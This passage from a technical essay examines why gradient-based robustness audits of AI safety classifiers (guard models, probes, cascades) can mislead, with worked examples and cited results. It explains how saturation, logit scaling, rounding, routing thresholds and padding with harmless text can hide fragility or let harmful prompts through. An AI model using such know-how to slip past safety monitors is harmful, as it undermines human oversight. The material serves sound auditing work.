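| Distance moved towards the threshold | Logit of A | p | Length of the gradient of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.999994 | 0.000049 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The probability p falls by less than two percentage points over the first two thirds of the distance to a flip. The gradient grows about 40,000-fold over the full distance.

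Measuring the curvature of p at the input helps only a little. Along the gradient, its absolute value is 0.00039 for A and 0.0057 for B, so A still looks flatter. If the auditor uses A's figure as the limit K in the curvature-corrected formula, the formula gives a radius of 50, which is much better than 10,000 but still more than 30 times too large.

The formula requires a K that holds along the whole path. The second derivative of the sigmoid never exceeds about 0.096 in absolute value, so K = 0.096 × 8², or about 6.2, is valid everywhere for A, and K = 0.006 is valid for B. These values of K give guaranteed radii of 0.40 for A and 3.8 for B. Both are correct lower bounds, and they rank the two classifiers correctly. An auditor can therefore derive a valid bound from p, but not from its slope and curvature at one saturated point.

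### Scaling the logits

Anyone who controls a classifier's output layer can produce a difference like the one between A and B. Suppose the operator multiplies all logits by a constant c > 0. Every logit stays on the same side of 0, so no decision at p = 0.5 changes. At any other threshold t, decisions stay the same if the operator also multiplies the logit threshold, log(t/(1 − t)), by c. The scaling multiplies both the margin and the logit gradient by c, so their ratio stays the same, and so does the true radius.

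The gradient of p does change. It becomes

c·q(1 − q)∇z, with q = 1/(1 + exp(−cz))

For any input off the boundary, c·q(1 − q) eventually shrinks like c·exp(−c|z|) as c grows, so a large enough c makes the gradient arbitrarily small. On the boundary, where z = 0, the gradient grows in proportion to c. Few test inputs lie that close to the boundary, so the average gradient size over a test set would usually fall.

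With c = 12, B's logit rises to 12 and its probability gradient falls from 0.049 to 0.000018, less than half of A's. With c = 20, the gradient falls to 0.00000001. Neither value of c changes B's decisions or its radius of 4. Dividing A's logits by 12 instead brings A to z = 1, where its probability gradient is 0.13. This is 2.7 times B's original gradient, which is also the ratio of the two radii. An auditor can fairly compare two linear classifiers by their probability gradients at an input where their logits are equal, but no single constant will equalise the logits across a whole test set.

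Ordinary training can saturate a classifier's probabilities without anyone intending to mislead an auditor. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as logits grow on examples the classifier already gets right, so longer training tends to make those logits larger. Two teams could train the same model for different lengths of time and get similar decisions but very different probability gradients.

The argument assumes that the system only compares the score with a threshold. In Anthropic's cascade, the final score is a weighted sum of a probe's score and a larger classifier's, so rescaling either one would change some decisions.

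### When the computer rounds p to 1

Computers store p with limited precision, so a large enough logit gives p = 1 exactly. The point at which this happens depends on the number format:

| Format | Gap between 1 and the next smaller number | Logit above which 1 is the nearest number to p |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits, common for running LLMs) | 0.0039 | 6.2 |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 0.00049 | 8.3 |
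| Single precision (32 bits) | 0.00000006 | 17.3 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 37.4 |

Software that evaluates 1/(1 + exp(−z)) step by step reaches 1 slightly earlier, at z ≈ 7.6 in half precision and z ≈ 16.6 in single precision, because the sum 1 + exp(−z) has already rounded to 1.

Once the stored p is 1, the computed p(1 − p) is zero, and so is the gradient of p. The linearised radius is then infinite, and p no longer determines the logit. This happens to Classifier A in half precision, even though its decision flips at a distance of 1.5.

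Tests that compare p before and after a small change become inaccurate sooner. Moving A's input 0.001 towards the boundary lowers z by 0.008 and p by about 0.00000005. This change in p is smaller than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1, so the measured change is either zero or one gap. Interfaces that print scores to two decimal places are even less precise, since they show 1.00 for every logit above 5.3.

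The problem is much worse near 1 than near 0, because floating-point numbers are far closer together near 0. Single precision can still represent p at z = −80. If a guard model reports the probability of "harmless" separately, an auditor can use it to recover a large positive logit even when the probability of "harmful" has rounded to 1.

### Defensive distillation

Researchers working on image classifiers made this mistake a decade ago. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation. The method relies on temperature, a number T that divides all logits before the softmax function (the sigmoid's counterpart for several classes) turns them into probabilities.

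The defender trains one network at a high temperature T and uses its probabilities as new labels for the training data. A second network of the same design then learns from those labels at the same temperature. Because T divides its logits during training, the second network has to learn large logits to give confident answers. The defender sets T back to 1 before using this network, which leaves the logits roughly T times larger than they need to be. This has the same effect as multiplying them by c = T.

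Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to below 0.5% and shrank the gradients used in the attack by a factor of 10³⁰. Saturation easily produces factors of that size, since exp(−69) is about 10⁻³⁰.

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that the distilled networks were still easy to fool. In *Defensive Distillation Is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they got the existing attack to work again by changing it so that saturation no longer interfered. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they introduced new attacks based on differences between logits, which succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. Distillation had shrunk the gradient without moving the decision boundary much further from the inputs.

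### Text classifiers that only seemed robust

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same thing can happen in text classifiers without anyone intending it. The main experiments use DeBERTa, a language model with about 110 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. The researchers ran four standard attacks on it: BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

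The simplest intervention was to divide the trained model's logits by a temperature far below 1. Average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%, and every decision on every possible review stayed the same. Even so, the attacks found far fewer flips. The table gives the percentage of reviews that each model still classified correctly:

| Model | No attack | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
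| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Same model, sharpened | 89.0 | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Same model, sharpened, attacker recalibrates | 89.0 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| DDi-AT | 87.9 | 39.2 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| DDi-AT, attacker recalibrates | 87.9 | 31.8 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

DDi-AT is an adversarial training method that Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues proposed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) to make classifiers robust. Its extreme confidence was unintended, and Raina and colleagues traced it to gradient normalisation, a step that rescales every training update to the same length. When they added this step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, average confidence rose to 99.96% and accuracy under PWWS rose from 20.4% to 53.0%. DDi-AT's confidence was about 97% without the step, or with the more common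 practice of shortening only very long updates.

An attacker can get around this by undoing the sharpening first. The attacker collects the classifier's logits on a labelled validation set and finds the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy loss there. The attacker then runs the attacks against the rescaled model and submits the altered reviews to the original. Dividing the logits by a temperature preserves their order, so a review that flips the rescaled model also flips the original. On the sharpened DeBERTa model, recalibration lowered average confidence to 90.4%, close to the model's accuracy of 89.0%, and nearly all of the apparent robustness disappeared.

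The team also made a model underconfident by setting its temperature very high. Its average confidence was 50.00007%, so its probabilities were far from 0 and 1, but dividing the logits by a huge number also shrinks the gradient of p. Recalibration failed to find a suitable temperature for this model, and accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack stayed at 31.5%. The team then searched directly for the temperature at which the attack did best, which lowered accuracy to 22.0%. That search is slower because it reruns the attack at every trial temperature. Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness evaluation include at least the simpler recalibration.

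Reusing attacks from another model was a weaker check. The DDi-AT model correctly classified 52.5% of the reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary model, but recalibration had shown that its true accuracy under a direct TextFooler attack was about 18%.

TextFooler and PWWS use no gradients. They rank the words of a review by how much each one influences the output, then try replacements. To see why the attacks still failed, the team compared the word rankings on the ordinary and the sharpened model. The average rank correlation was only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler. With two classes and exact arithmetic, sharpening shouldn't reorder the words, because p rises whenever z rises, so rounding probably causes much of the difference. An auditor who suspects hidden gradients will often try an attack that uses none, but this check can miss saturation if the attack relies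 on the same saturated probabilities.

One part of defensive distillation, training at a high temperature, did improve robustness. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at a temperature of 200, without distillation, and measured its robustness after recalibration. Accuracy under PWWS was 31.5%, compared with 21.4% for the same training at T = 1, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point. They suggest that high-temperature training makes predictions harder to flip by pushing the classes' logits further apart, but they leave a rigorous account to future work. Larger gaps can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all logits by a constant greater than 1 also enlarges the gaps but leaves every radius unchanged.

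Results were similar on other data and models. On AG News, a set of news articles in four classes, sharpening raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. The team tested only encoder models, which output class scores directly, not the generative LLMs that guard models are usually built on.

### How saturated real classifiers are

Guard models also tend to be very confident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks, using the normalised likelihoods of the two verdict tokens as probabilities. On prompts from the WildGuardMix test set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The permissive version of Aegis-Guard was less extreme but still tended towards confidences above 90%.

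Much of this confidence was unjustified. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For prompts, it averaged from 14.4% for WildGuard, the lowest of the models, to 28.5% for Llama Guard, the highest. On prompts that contained jailbreak attacks, WildGuard reached an F1 score of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

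These figures don't show how small the gradients are. A confidence between 90% and 100% covers every logit from about 2.2 upwards, and over that range p(1 − p) falls from 0.09 towards zero. Calibration error doesn't reveal their size either, because a perfectly calibrated classifier that is right 99.999% of the time is still heavily saturated and has tiny probability gradients.

Temperature scaling also worked less well on the guard models than on the sharpened DeBERTa. Liu and colleagues chose each guard model's temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the other benchmarks. Average calibration error on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3% for Llama Guard, from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard, and not at all for Llama Guard 3. Recalibrating a guard model on one dataset may therefore leave its probabilities saturated on another.

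One of their smaller experiments shows how saturation can hide a real reaction. Liu and colleagues gave six guard models an input consisting of a single space and another consisting of the single word "unsafe", and recorded the probability of the verdict "safe" each time. Converting those probabilities into logits changes the picture:

| Guard model | "Safe" for a space | "Safe" for the word "unsafe" | Fall in percentage points | Fall in logits |
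|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% | 57.3 | 2.63 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 2.88 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% | 37.4 | 2.13 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% | 19.9 | 1.38 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% | 36.6 | 1.75 |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% | 7.5 | 2.85 |

WildGuard's output changed the least of the six classifiers in probability, but in logits it changed more than Llama Guard's and about as much as Llama Guard 2's. With a threshold of 0.5, the word moved WildGuard 54% of the way to the threshold in logits but only 15% of the way in probability.

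For image classifiers there are newer and more detailed measurements. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, a paper about preventing others from copying a classifier through its outputs, report the top probability and the gap between the two highest logits for three networks:

| Test set | Median top probability | Median gap | Gap exceeded by 10% of images | Images with a gap below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
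| CIFAR-10 | above 0.99999 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 2.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.9996 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 13.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a gap of 21 makes the top probability round to exactly 1 in single precision, so a gradient test on p would return zero for at least a tenth of the images. For all three networks, a minority of images are close to a flip, and those images would account for most of the average gradient of p.

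The Tiny-ImageNet network was more saturated than the CIFAR-100 network, although it distinguishes twice as many classes. It started from a strong pretrained model, whereas the CIFAR-100 network was trained from scratch. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that overconfidence depends on model quality, not the number of classes. Three networks are weak evidence for this, but guard models also start from strong pretrained models, so the finding is a reason to expect saturation in them too.

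Their experiments also show that a saturated classifier can lose accuracy abruptly. Their first defence adds a penalty to the log-probabilities that the classifier returns. On both CIFAR sets, penalty strengths up to about 0.2 changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, but a strength of 0.5 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 12.2 points. The penalty changes the classifier's output rather than its input, but as with classifier A, the effect of a small change was a poor guide to the effect of a larger one.

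### Using logits or full bounds instead

Some recent methods avoid saturation by differentiating the logit. One of them, *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026), classifies inputs that combine several types of data, such as heart scans and patient records, when some of the data is missing. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each image patch or table entry contributes to the prediction, then gives less weight to those that contribute little.

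Shi and colleagues considered taking the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the predicted class. With respect to the logits, that gradient is the vector of probabilities minus a vector that has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. For a confident prediction the two vectors nearly cancel, so informative parts of the input could get scores close to zero. They therefore differentiate the logit of the predicted class instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide the credit for a prediction among input features, also defines the quantity to explain as the logit or another pre-softmax score.

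For a guard model with two verdict tokens, the auditor should take the gradient of the difference between their logits. Adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change p, so the gradient of either logit alone includes changes that don't affect the decision.

Another option is to keep the loss but drop the linear approximation. In *How Accurate Is Accurate Enough?*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) study how much numerical error a step inside a learning system can tolerate before the loss or its gradient changes too much. They note that when probabilities are highly saturated, first-order sensitivity is close to zero and higher-order terms can matter a lot, so they compute all their reported tolerances from the full nonlinear bound.

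Their work concerns numerical error and not attacks, but the same mathematics applies to classifier A. If the logit of a correctly flagged input falls by Δ, the loss rises by exactly

log(1 + (1 − p)(exp(Δ) − 1))

For small Δ, the loss rises by about (1 − p)Δ. A fall of 12 brings A to its threshold. The linear approximation predicts a rise in loss of 0.00007, but the actual rise is 0.69.

### What saturation does not affect

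Saturation distorts the probability and whatever an auditor computes from it. The logit z, its margin, its gradient and its Hessian remain as informative as before. The probability gradient ∇p also still points in the same direction as ∇z, unless rounding has set it to zero. An auditor who has ∇p and an unrounded p can recover ∇z by dividing ∇p by p(1 − p).

The robust radius and robust accuracy also stay the same when the operator rescales the logits. The false-alarm and detection rates don't change either, as long as the operator adjusts the threshold to match. Attacks that use only the classifier's labels work as before, and human red-teamers who see only whether the system blocked them won't notice any difference.

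Ranking classifiers by the length of ∇z alone still leaves a scale problem, because that length grows with the logits. Dividing the margin by the gradient length removes this dependence on scale, as long as the auditor measures the margin from the correct logit threshold. The resulting ratio still requires a usable logit gradient, which some networks don't provide for reasons unrelated to saturation.

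## Other ways a classifier's gradients can mislead

An auditor who differentiates the logit avoids saturation at the output, but the logit's gradient may also be useless. The standard account of how this happens is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined image-classifier defences that had withstood their designers' gradient-based attacks and found three forms of gradient masking.

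### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some step in the network rounds its input or makes a numerical error. A rounding step has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps, where it has no slope. One defence, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally in the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The defended network classified 50% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under its designers' own attack and none under BPDA, with the same limit on how much each image could be changed.

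Classifiers that contain randomness have stochastic gradients, which vary between runs, so a gradient computed on one run describes only that run. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. An attack that averaged the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT) reduced accuracy to 0%.

Gradients can vanish or explode in very long computations, where repeated multiplication makes them tiny or enormous. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model to clean each image step by step before classifying it. PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy under attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%.

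"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a large machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The designers of those defences had tested them with gradients and believed the results. These findings don't show how many of today's safety classifiers have the same problem.

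Rounding is also common in LLMs. If an operator rounds a guard model's activations to 8 bits to save computation, the rounding acts as a step function, so the gradient through that layer is zero unless the software substitutes a nonzero slope.

### CLEVER and the staircase

One gradient at one point is easy to mask, so an auditor might sample many. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the CLEVER score, which estimates the local Lipschitz constant in this way:

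1. Take the margin, which is the predicted class's logit minus another class's logit.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the input, compute the length of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme value theory allows only three families of limiting distribution for a maximum, and this one has a finite upper end. The fitted upper end is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
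5. Divide the margin at the input by this estimate. The result, capped at the radius of the ball, is the score.

With these settings, one score takes 512,000 gradients, far more than AutoAttack needs, so CLEVER in its original form is not a low-compute test.

The score is meant to be a lower bound on the change needed to flip an image's classification, so it should never exceed the size of a change known to flip it. The averages for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network looked plausible, with a score of 0.072 and a change of 0.195 for the strongest ℓ2 attack. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, the ℓ2 score was larger than a change known to flip the classification for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of images.

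Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a counterexample to CLEVER, which estimates a network's robustness from sampled gradients. If the inputs to any fragile network are first rounded to one of 255 levels per unit, the network works as before, apart from the lost precision. But its gradient is now zero at practically every point, so CLEVER samples only zeros, estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero, and rates the network as extremely robust.

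CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up one trillionth of each step, the slope on a ramp is a trillion, but the chance that any of 512,000 samples of a 3,072-coordinate image lands on one is only about 0.2%. Narrower ramps raise the true Lipschitz constant and make CLEVER less likely to detect it.

He added that sigmoid units inside a network can saturate until the computer rounds their gradient to zero, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. An auditor who gets a good score can't tell whether the model is robust or the method has failed.

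Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation at the output, and is meant for people who can see inside the network and can therefore apply BPDA to a rounding step. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, with the runner-up class as the target. The average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with colours rounded to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masked versions no longer looked more robust. They concluded that this remedied Goodfellow's concerns.

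The reply solves one of these problems, since BPDA handles a staircase that the auditor knows about and can replace. Differentiating the logit does not help with sigmoid units deeper in the network, and the reply offers no way to detect masking that nobody has pointed out. A vendor who wanted to pass an audit could add Goodfellow's ramps with hardly any effect on the classifier's verdicts. Goodfellow's basic objection, that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, still holds, and the Inception-v3 results support it even though that network was not deliberately masked.

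CLEVER also infers the steepness near an input from gradients measured far away from it, because in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. If the samples are spread evenly through an ℓ2 ball of radius 5, as the method prescribes, fewer than one in a trillion falls within 4.95 of the original image. The flips on the CIFAR-10 network occurred at a distance of about 0.2.

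Weng and colleagues also introduced a second-order score, which samples the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and uses the estimated maximum as K in the curvature-corrected formula. The formula gives a valid bound only if K is the true maximum, which sampling can underestimate here too. On a small network, the second-order score averaged 0.026 and the first-order score 0.024, while an attack succeeded at 0.101.

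### A checklist that can miss masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a classifier's gradients are masked:

- Attacks that take one gradient step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks that use no gradients do better than attacks that use them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds flips where gradient attacks find none.
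- A larger limit on the change doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

Each sign means that an attack is performing worse than it should. These signs still appear in recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers trained on voting data, reports that success against one network did not rise steadily as the attack's budget increased. Two other networks had gradients of exactly zero because their two-class outputs had rounded to 0 and 1.

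Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat a clean result as proof that their defences didn't rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, refuted this with Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and shows none of the five signs. They compared adversarially trained networks with and without the noise. The table gives accuracy for one noise setting on each of two networks, under a ten-step attack:

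| Network | Without noise | With noise, ordinary attack | With noise, attack averages gradients over the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seemed to add almost ten percentage points on ResNet-50, but it made the network easier to fool. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in every configuration they tried under this attack. They recommend adding the averaged attack to the checklist, but say the checklist may still miss some masking.

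An auditor can therefore use the checklist to show that gradients are masked, but not to rule masking out. The unlimited attack is particularly easy to apply to a safety classifier, because an attacker who may change the embeddings of a harmful prompt by any amount can turn them into the embeddings of a harmless one. If an unlimited attack fails to flip the verdict, the attack is broken and the radii that the auditor derived from it are unreliable.

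### Pooling over tokens

Some masking comes from ordinary design choices. A probe scores every token, and a rule combines those scores into one. McKenzie and colleagues compared several rules, including the mean over all tokens, the maximum, and the highest average over any window of consecutive tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that softmax-weighted averages caused false alarms on long texts. Their MultiMax probe instead uses the highest-scoring token for each of its heads (separate scorers within the probe), which also keeps a long harmless text from diluting the score of a short harmful passage.

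If a classifier's output z is the largest of the token scores w·aᵢ, the gradient of z is w at the top token's activations and zero at all the others. If z is instead the largest average score over any window of ten tokens, the gradient is a tenth of w at each of the ten positions in the top window.

Suppose a harmful prompt has 100 tokens, w has length 0.5 and the logit threshold is 0. One token scores 3.01 and the rest score 3. The table compares a mean probe and a max probe with these same weights, and measures changes over the activations of all 100 tokens together:

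| | Mean probe | Max probe |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 3.01 |
| Length of the logit gradient | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| First-order radius | 60 | 6 |
| True radius | 60 | 60 |
| Appended tokens scoring −1 that are needed to flip the verdict | 301 | No number is enough |

The mean probe and the max probe have equal radii, because an attacker has to push all 100 tokens below the threshold to stop the max probe from flagging the text. The gradient test nevertheless rates the mean probe ten times more robust. An attacker can also beat the mean probe by adding harmless text. This doesn't work against the max probe in an LLM that reads from left to right, because appended text doesn't change earlier activations and so can't lower the maximum. Gradients don't measure this difference, since adding tokens is not a small change to existing ones.

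For a flagged input, the first-order estimate for a max over linear scores is at least conservative, because the maximum never falls by more than its gradient predicts. But the estimate is a poor guide to which words matter. When an LLM reads from left to right, every token after the top-scoring one has a gradient of zero, including the tokens of a second harmful passage that would keep the prompt flagged if someone removed the first.

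Auditors should also check whether they are differentiating the training version of a probe or the deployed one, because the two may compute different functions. Kramár and colleagues, for example, apply the hard maximum when the probe is in use but not always during training.

### Thresholds and cascades

The final verdict, flag or no flag, has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the decision threshold, where the gradient is undefined. An auditor can differentiate the score behind the verdict instead, but in a cascade that score can also jump. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the larger classifier contributes to the score only if the probe's score exceeds a routing threshold.

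This example uses the deployed weights, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger classifier, but the other numbers are made up. The system flags an exchange if the final logit exceeds 0, and it runs the larger classifier only if the probe's logit exceeds −1.1. Suppose that for a harmful exchange the probe's logit is −1 and the larger classifier's is 10, so the final logit is 3.95. If both logit gradients have length 0.5 and point the same way, the first-order radius is 7.9. But a change of just over 0.2 takes the probe's logit below −1.1. The larger classifier is then not run, the final logit becomes about −1.1, and the exchange passes, so the first-order radius is about 40 times too large.

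To avoid this, an auditor can compute a margin at each threshold, including the routing threshold, and report the smallest of the resulting radii.

Some classifiers used as the first stage of a cascade have no useful gradients. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests cascades that start with small models, one of them LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Each tree's output is constant between its cut-off points, so its slope is zero on almost every input, and a gradient test would have found the LightGBM stage insensitive. The first stages escalated a prompt only if their probability fell within a set band around the decision boundary, but on deliberately obfuscated prompts they were often confident and wrong. With the narrowest band, the cascade escalated about 6% of the obfuscated prompts. Widening the band until it escalated 55% raised the F1 score by 33 points.

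### Saturated hidden units

Saturation can also happen inside a network, where switching from p to z doesn't help. A hidden unit with a sigmoid-like activation function has almost no slope once its input is large. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) present this saturation as a benefit.

One study modified T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters, and trained it to summarise news articles. In each feed-forward layer, the part that transforms each token separately, it allowed only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease, so raising an input to this part can never lower any of its outputs. The study attacked the models with HotFlip, which used gradients to choose five tokens and their replacements, and counted an attack as successful if the loss rose by more than 10%. The attack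 succeeded on 63 of 100 articles against an ordinary fine-tuned model and on 19 against the modified model. Summary quality fell slightly, from 25.0 to 24.2 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary.

The proposed explanation is that some hidden units saturate and stop contributing to the gradient. Because the weights are non-negative, further increases in the layer's inputs can't bring these units out of saturation, so HotFlip has weaker gradients to follow. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a local effect that weakens gradient-based attacks, and they claim no guarantee. But weakening the attacker's gradients is gradient masking by definition, unless the harmful token swaps have also become rarer or less damaging.

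Their other attack searched for short strings of tokens that would raise the loss on any article, but it raised the loss by less than 1% on every model, too little to distinguish them. The team also repeated HotFlip with two more random seeds and took the identical results as confirmation. But the repeats used the same trained models, so they don't show whether a newly trained monotone model would behave the same way. None of these experiments involved a safety classifier or a jailbreak.

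Numerical limits in computing gradients can make a network look more robust than it is. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) reported that networks with highly saturated units resisted even iterative attacks. On some images, 1,000 rounds of optimisation failed to change the classification, while one or two were usually enough for an ordinary network. In a comment on that paper, Brendel and Bethge (2017) showed that the attacks had failed because of these limits. With a simple, more stable gradient estimate, they attacked the saturated networks successfully and efficiently.

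The monotone model could still be more robust. Its constraints do restrict how a disturbance can pass through the feed-forward layers, and its loss rose by less under the swaps that HotFlip chose (0.14, compared with 0.35). Several experiments could separate real robustness from masking:

- Try the swaps that HotFlip found on the ordinary model on the monotone one. They don't depend on the monotone model's gradients.
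- Choose swaps by running the model and measuring the loss, with the same limit of five tokens for both models.
- Repeat HotFlip with BPDA, giving saturated units an artificial slope in the backward pass.

If the monotone model's advantage survived all three, masking would be an unlikely explanation. A proof would be stronger still. A monotone function's outputs over a box of inputs always lie between its values at the lowest and highest corners, so a single feed-forward part is easy to bound. This doesn't extend to the whole model, because the attention layers are unconstrained.

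### When the measure changes but the classifier doesn't

A network can compute exactly the same function with many different sets of weights. Some sensitivity measures give different values for these sets, so they can't be measures of robustness.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines one based on flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights do. For a last layer with weight matrix W (one row per class), features h and class probabilities pᵢ, the proxy is

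‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − Σpᵢ²)

Adding the same vector to every row of W adds the same amount to every logit. The softmax cancels that amount, so no probability changes, but ‖W‖ can grow without limit, and the proxy grows with it. The effect can be modest. In five CIFAR-10 networks, the proxy started training 10% to 12% above its minimum, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) then brought it close to the minimum. But rewriting the same classifier in a standard form, with one class's row set to zero, doubled the proxy on average. For a classifier with two verdicts, the last factor equals 2p(1 − p), so saturation shrinks this measure too.

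Walter and colleagues used the proxy in 2026 to derive a robustness certificate. Opazo shows that the certificate is also wrong because it omits the first-order term. Its derivation assumes that the gradient is zero once training has minimised the average loss, but the gradients of individual examples can cancel in the average without any of them being zero. In his counterexample, three training examples have the same input, x = 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0, so the average loss is lowest when the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving x to 0.99 then raises the loss on a class 1 example by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the certificate's formula allows.

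The omission also matters in trained networks. Opazo changed the features of 2,048 images in five networks and allowed the loss to rise by 0.10. For 24% of the network–image pairs, the radius computed from curvature alone permitted a larger rise. His corrected bound restores the gradient and replaces ‖W‖ with D, the largest distance between any two rows of W. A change of length s to the features then raises the loss by at most

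s‖∇loss‖ + D²s²/8

Adding a common vector to the rows doesn't affect D. The bound holds for every change to the features, but it covers changes to the text or image only if the auditor can also put an upper limit on how fast the features change with the input.

Gradients with respect to the weights have a similar defect. In an attention layer, the scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, the query and key projections. Multiplying one matrix by c and dividing the other by c changes no output, but it divides the first matrix's gradient by c and multiplies the second's by c. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that such rescalings can produce any ranking of attention heads by gradient size, provided the gradients aren't zero. In one experiment, Kim wrote the same sentiment classifier in two ways and removed from each version the 22 heads ranked lowest by gradient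 size. The two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model was right on 94.84% of validation examples and the other on 50.92%, which is close to guessing.

Auditors who study robustness need gradients with respect to the input, which this problem doesn't affect, because two sets of weights that give the same function of x also give the same derivatives with respect to x. Kim notes, however, that gradients with respect to activations can change, and a probe's gradient is one of these. If an operator halves every activation that a probe reads and doubles the probe's weights, every logit stays the same, but ‖w‖ doubles and the radius m/‖w‖ halves. Dividing the margin by the gradient corrects for rescaled logits but not for rescaled activations. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on activations from layer 31 of an 80-layer model, before normalisation. A radius for a probe on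 normalised activations, or on another layer, would be in different units.

Text classifiers have this problem at the input too, because the real input is a list of tokens and the embeddings are an internal representation of it. If an operator doubles every number in the embedding table and halves the result before the first layer, the classifier's verdicts don't change, but the gradient with respect to the embeddings halves and the radius doubles. The distances between tokens' embeddings also double, so an auditor can remove the effect by dividing the radius by the distance from each token's embedding to its nearest neighbour.

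## How well gradient and curvature measures predict robustness

An auditor who takes a low gradient score as a sign of robustness relies on three premises:

- If the gradient is small, small changes to the input barely change the output.
- If the output barely changes, the decision stays the same.
- The small changes that the test covers include the ones that matter in use.

Rounding steps, saturated probabilities and routing thresholds show that this argument can fail, but not how often it fails for classifiers not designed to defeat it. To find out, researchers have to compute a score on several models, attack the same models and compare the results. Most of these comparisons use image classifiers.

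### Small gradients and stable outputs

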